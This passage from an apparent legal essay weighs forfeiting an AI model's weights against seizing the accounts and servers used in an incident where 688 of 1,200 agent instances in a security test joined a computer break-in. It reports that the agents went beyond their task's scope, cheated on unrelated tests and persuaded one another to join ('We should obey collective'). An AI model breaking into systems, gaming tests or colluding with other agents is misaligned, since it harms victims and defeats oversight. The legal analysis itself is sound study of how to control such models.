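The developer next asks for the weights back until the trial, because it is losing customers every day. The new law would presumably bar release if further break-ins were likely. The developer points out that the customers' 60,000 instances did nothing wrong. It offers to run the model only for ordinary customers, with no access to outside computers and no way for instances to contact one another.

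To accept that offer, the judge would have to say which instances may run. She would allow one that answers questions about tax law and forbid one that tests a bank's security, but one that books a hotel room is harder to classify because it needs access to the hotel's website. Liebesman and Young quote a warning from Lemley and Casey that an effective order of this kind needs "extreme foresight and extreme precision". Engineers would also have to turn the judge's words into code, and might misunderstand them.

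The developer has two arguments left at trial. The first is that the test was at fault. Newsbeast reports that, in the real incident, METR found that somebody had mistakenly given the agents an impossible task. To answer that argument, the government would have to compare the 688 instances that joined the break-in with the 512 that did not. If the two groups had received different instructions, those might be the better explanation. If all 1,200 had the same instructions, the government would need to know whether the 512 refused to join or never had the chance.

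The developer can also argue that forfeiting the whole model would be an excessive fine. The 688 instances were about 1.1% of the 61,200 that were running, but 57% of those in the test. A judge who thought proportion mattered would have to decide which percentage to use, and that depends on whether the customers' instances would have behaved the same way in the test.

### Proceeding against the accounts and computing power

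The government could instead proceed against the login accounts the 688 instances used, any money they controlled and the servers they ran on. The caption might be *United States v. 688 User Accounts and Associated Servers*. The government would already need to know which instances took part, because it would have to list their accounts.

It would be much easier to prove that the accounts were connected to the break-in than that the weights were. If the records show that one account entered the victim's computer, that account was obviously a means of committing the break-in. The host can suspend the accounts in minutes, wherever the officers are, and the customers' instances can keep running.

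Seizing servers is less precise. Suppose each group of chips runs a hundred instances, so that the 1,200 in the test occupy twelve groups. If the 688 participants are packed into seven groups, seizing those groups stops only twelve bystanders. If they are spread across all twelve, the officers have to seize every group and stop all 512 bystanders. The officers could instead ask the host to shut down individual instances, but that would again require identifying each one.

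Notice might reach no one if an instance had opened an account with another company under an invented name. The government would send its letter to the email address the instance had given, and the instance, which is no longer running, might have been the only one checking it. The account would probably go to the government by default. The developer would receive notice about its own accounts and could file a claim. The host could defend its servers as an innocent owner and would probably get them back quickly, since no one needs to hold a server once somebody has cleared it.

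This case would harm outsiders much less than seizing the weights would, and almost everyone who lost something could appear in court. But it would do little to prevent another break-in, because the developer could start 688 new instances from the same weights that afternoon, with new accounts on other servers.

| Step | Weights: must the court identify an instance? | Accounts and computing: must it identify an instance? | Who is heard? |
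|---|---|---|---|
| Caption | No | Yes, to list the accounts | Only the government |
| Ground | Only enough to show that the break-in came from this model | Yes, to connect each account to the break-in | Only the government |
| Seizure | No, unless some instances may keep running | Yes, or officers will stop bystanders too | Only the government |
| Notice | No | Sometimes, to find out who controlled an account | Nobody yet |
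| Claims | No | No, once the accounts are listed | Developer, hosts and secured lenders |
| Release | No past instance, but the terms must say which future ones may run | Usually no | Government and claimants |
| Judgment | Yes, if the developer blames the test or says the penalty is excessive | Yes, if a claimant disputes the connection | Government and claimants |

Naming the weights therefore avoids the instance question in the caption, and mostly avoids it until somebody asks for the model back. The judge then has to sort instances into groups, for example by whether they joined or whether they may run, though she seldom has to pick out one culprit among the 688. Sorting is easier than finding a single guilty instance because she can describe a group by its instructions or its access to other computers. But it still depends on records that the developer holds, and a government that asks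 for everything to be forfeited has to explain why the 60,000 belong in the same group as the 688.

### A restraint without a culprit

A government lawyer might reply that if the weights make any instance likely to join a break-in, the court doesn't need to know which ones did so in July. When a regulator recalls cars with faulty brakes, it doesn't wait to find out which car will crash. The 60,000 customer instances run on the same weights, so the lawyer would say the court can stop them without accusing them of anything.

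The real incident gives this reply some support. According to Newsbeast, many agents acknowledged in their messages that the attack was outside the scope of their test, but almost all of them took part anyway. OpenAI's agents also cheated on tests unrelated to cybersecurity, including one about a protein database and one about a spreadsheet. Jeffrey Ladish of the research group Palisade thought this suggested that the bad behaviour had a deeper cause. If so, the cause is more likely to be in the weights than in the instructions for one test.

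But the agents also influenced one another. Mother Jones quotes one agent's reasoning, "We should obey collective". That agent tried to delay, then apparently let the others persuade it to try an experiment that would make it fail its own task. It might never have done this alone. The weights may therefore dispose an agent to act dangerously only in certain conditions, and a court would need to know which ones.

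Experts could start new instances from the seized weights and put them in test situations. Suppose 600 out of 1,000 join a break-in when they are in contact with others already doing it, but only 2 out of 1,000 break in when alone. The sensible order would then forbid the developer to run instances in contact with one another and leave most of the customers' instances working. If 600 out of 1,000 broke in when alone, the case for stopping all the instances would be much stronger. Either order would rest on tests of new instances, so nobody would have to reconstruct what each of the original 1,200 had done.

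That seems to me a good answer to the problem of finding a culprit, but it makes forfeiture an odd way to get there.

Forfeiture law asks whether property had a connection to an offence that has already happened, whereas these tests are about what a model would do next. A legislature would have to decide how much danger is too much and who should measure it. It would also have to require regular review, because the developer might retrain the model and remove the danger. The EU's power to have a model restricted or recalled is closer to such a scheme than any American forfeiture statute, and the EU exercises it by ordering the provider to act.

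The in rem form would still help with a stolen copy, like the one on the rented server in Virginia. If a court had already found, after proper tests, that the model was too dangerous to run, officers could match the hashes and seize the copy without knowing what any instance of it had done. If the thief had altered the file, somebody would have to show by other means that it was still the same model.
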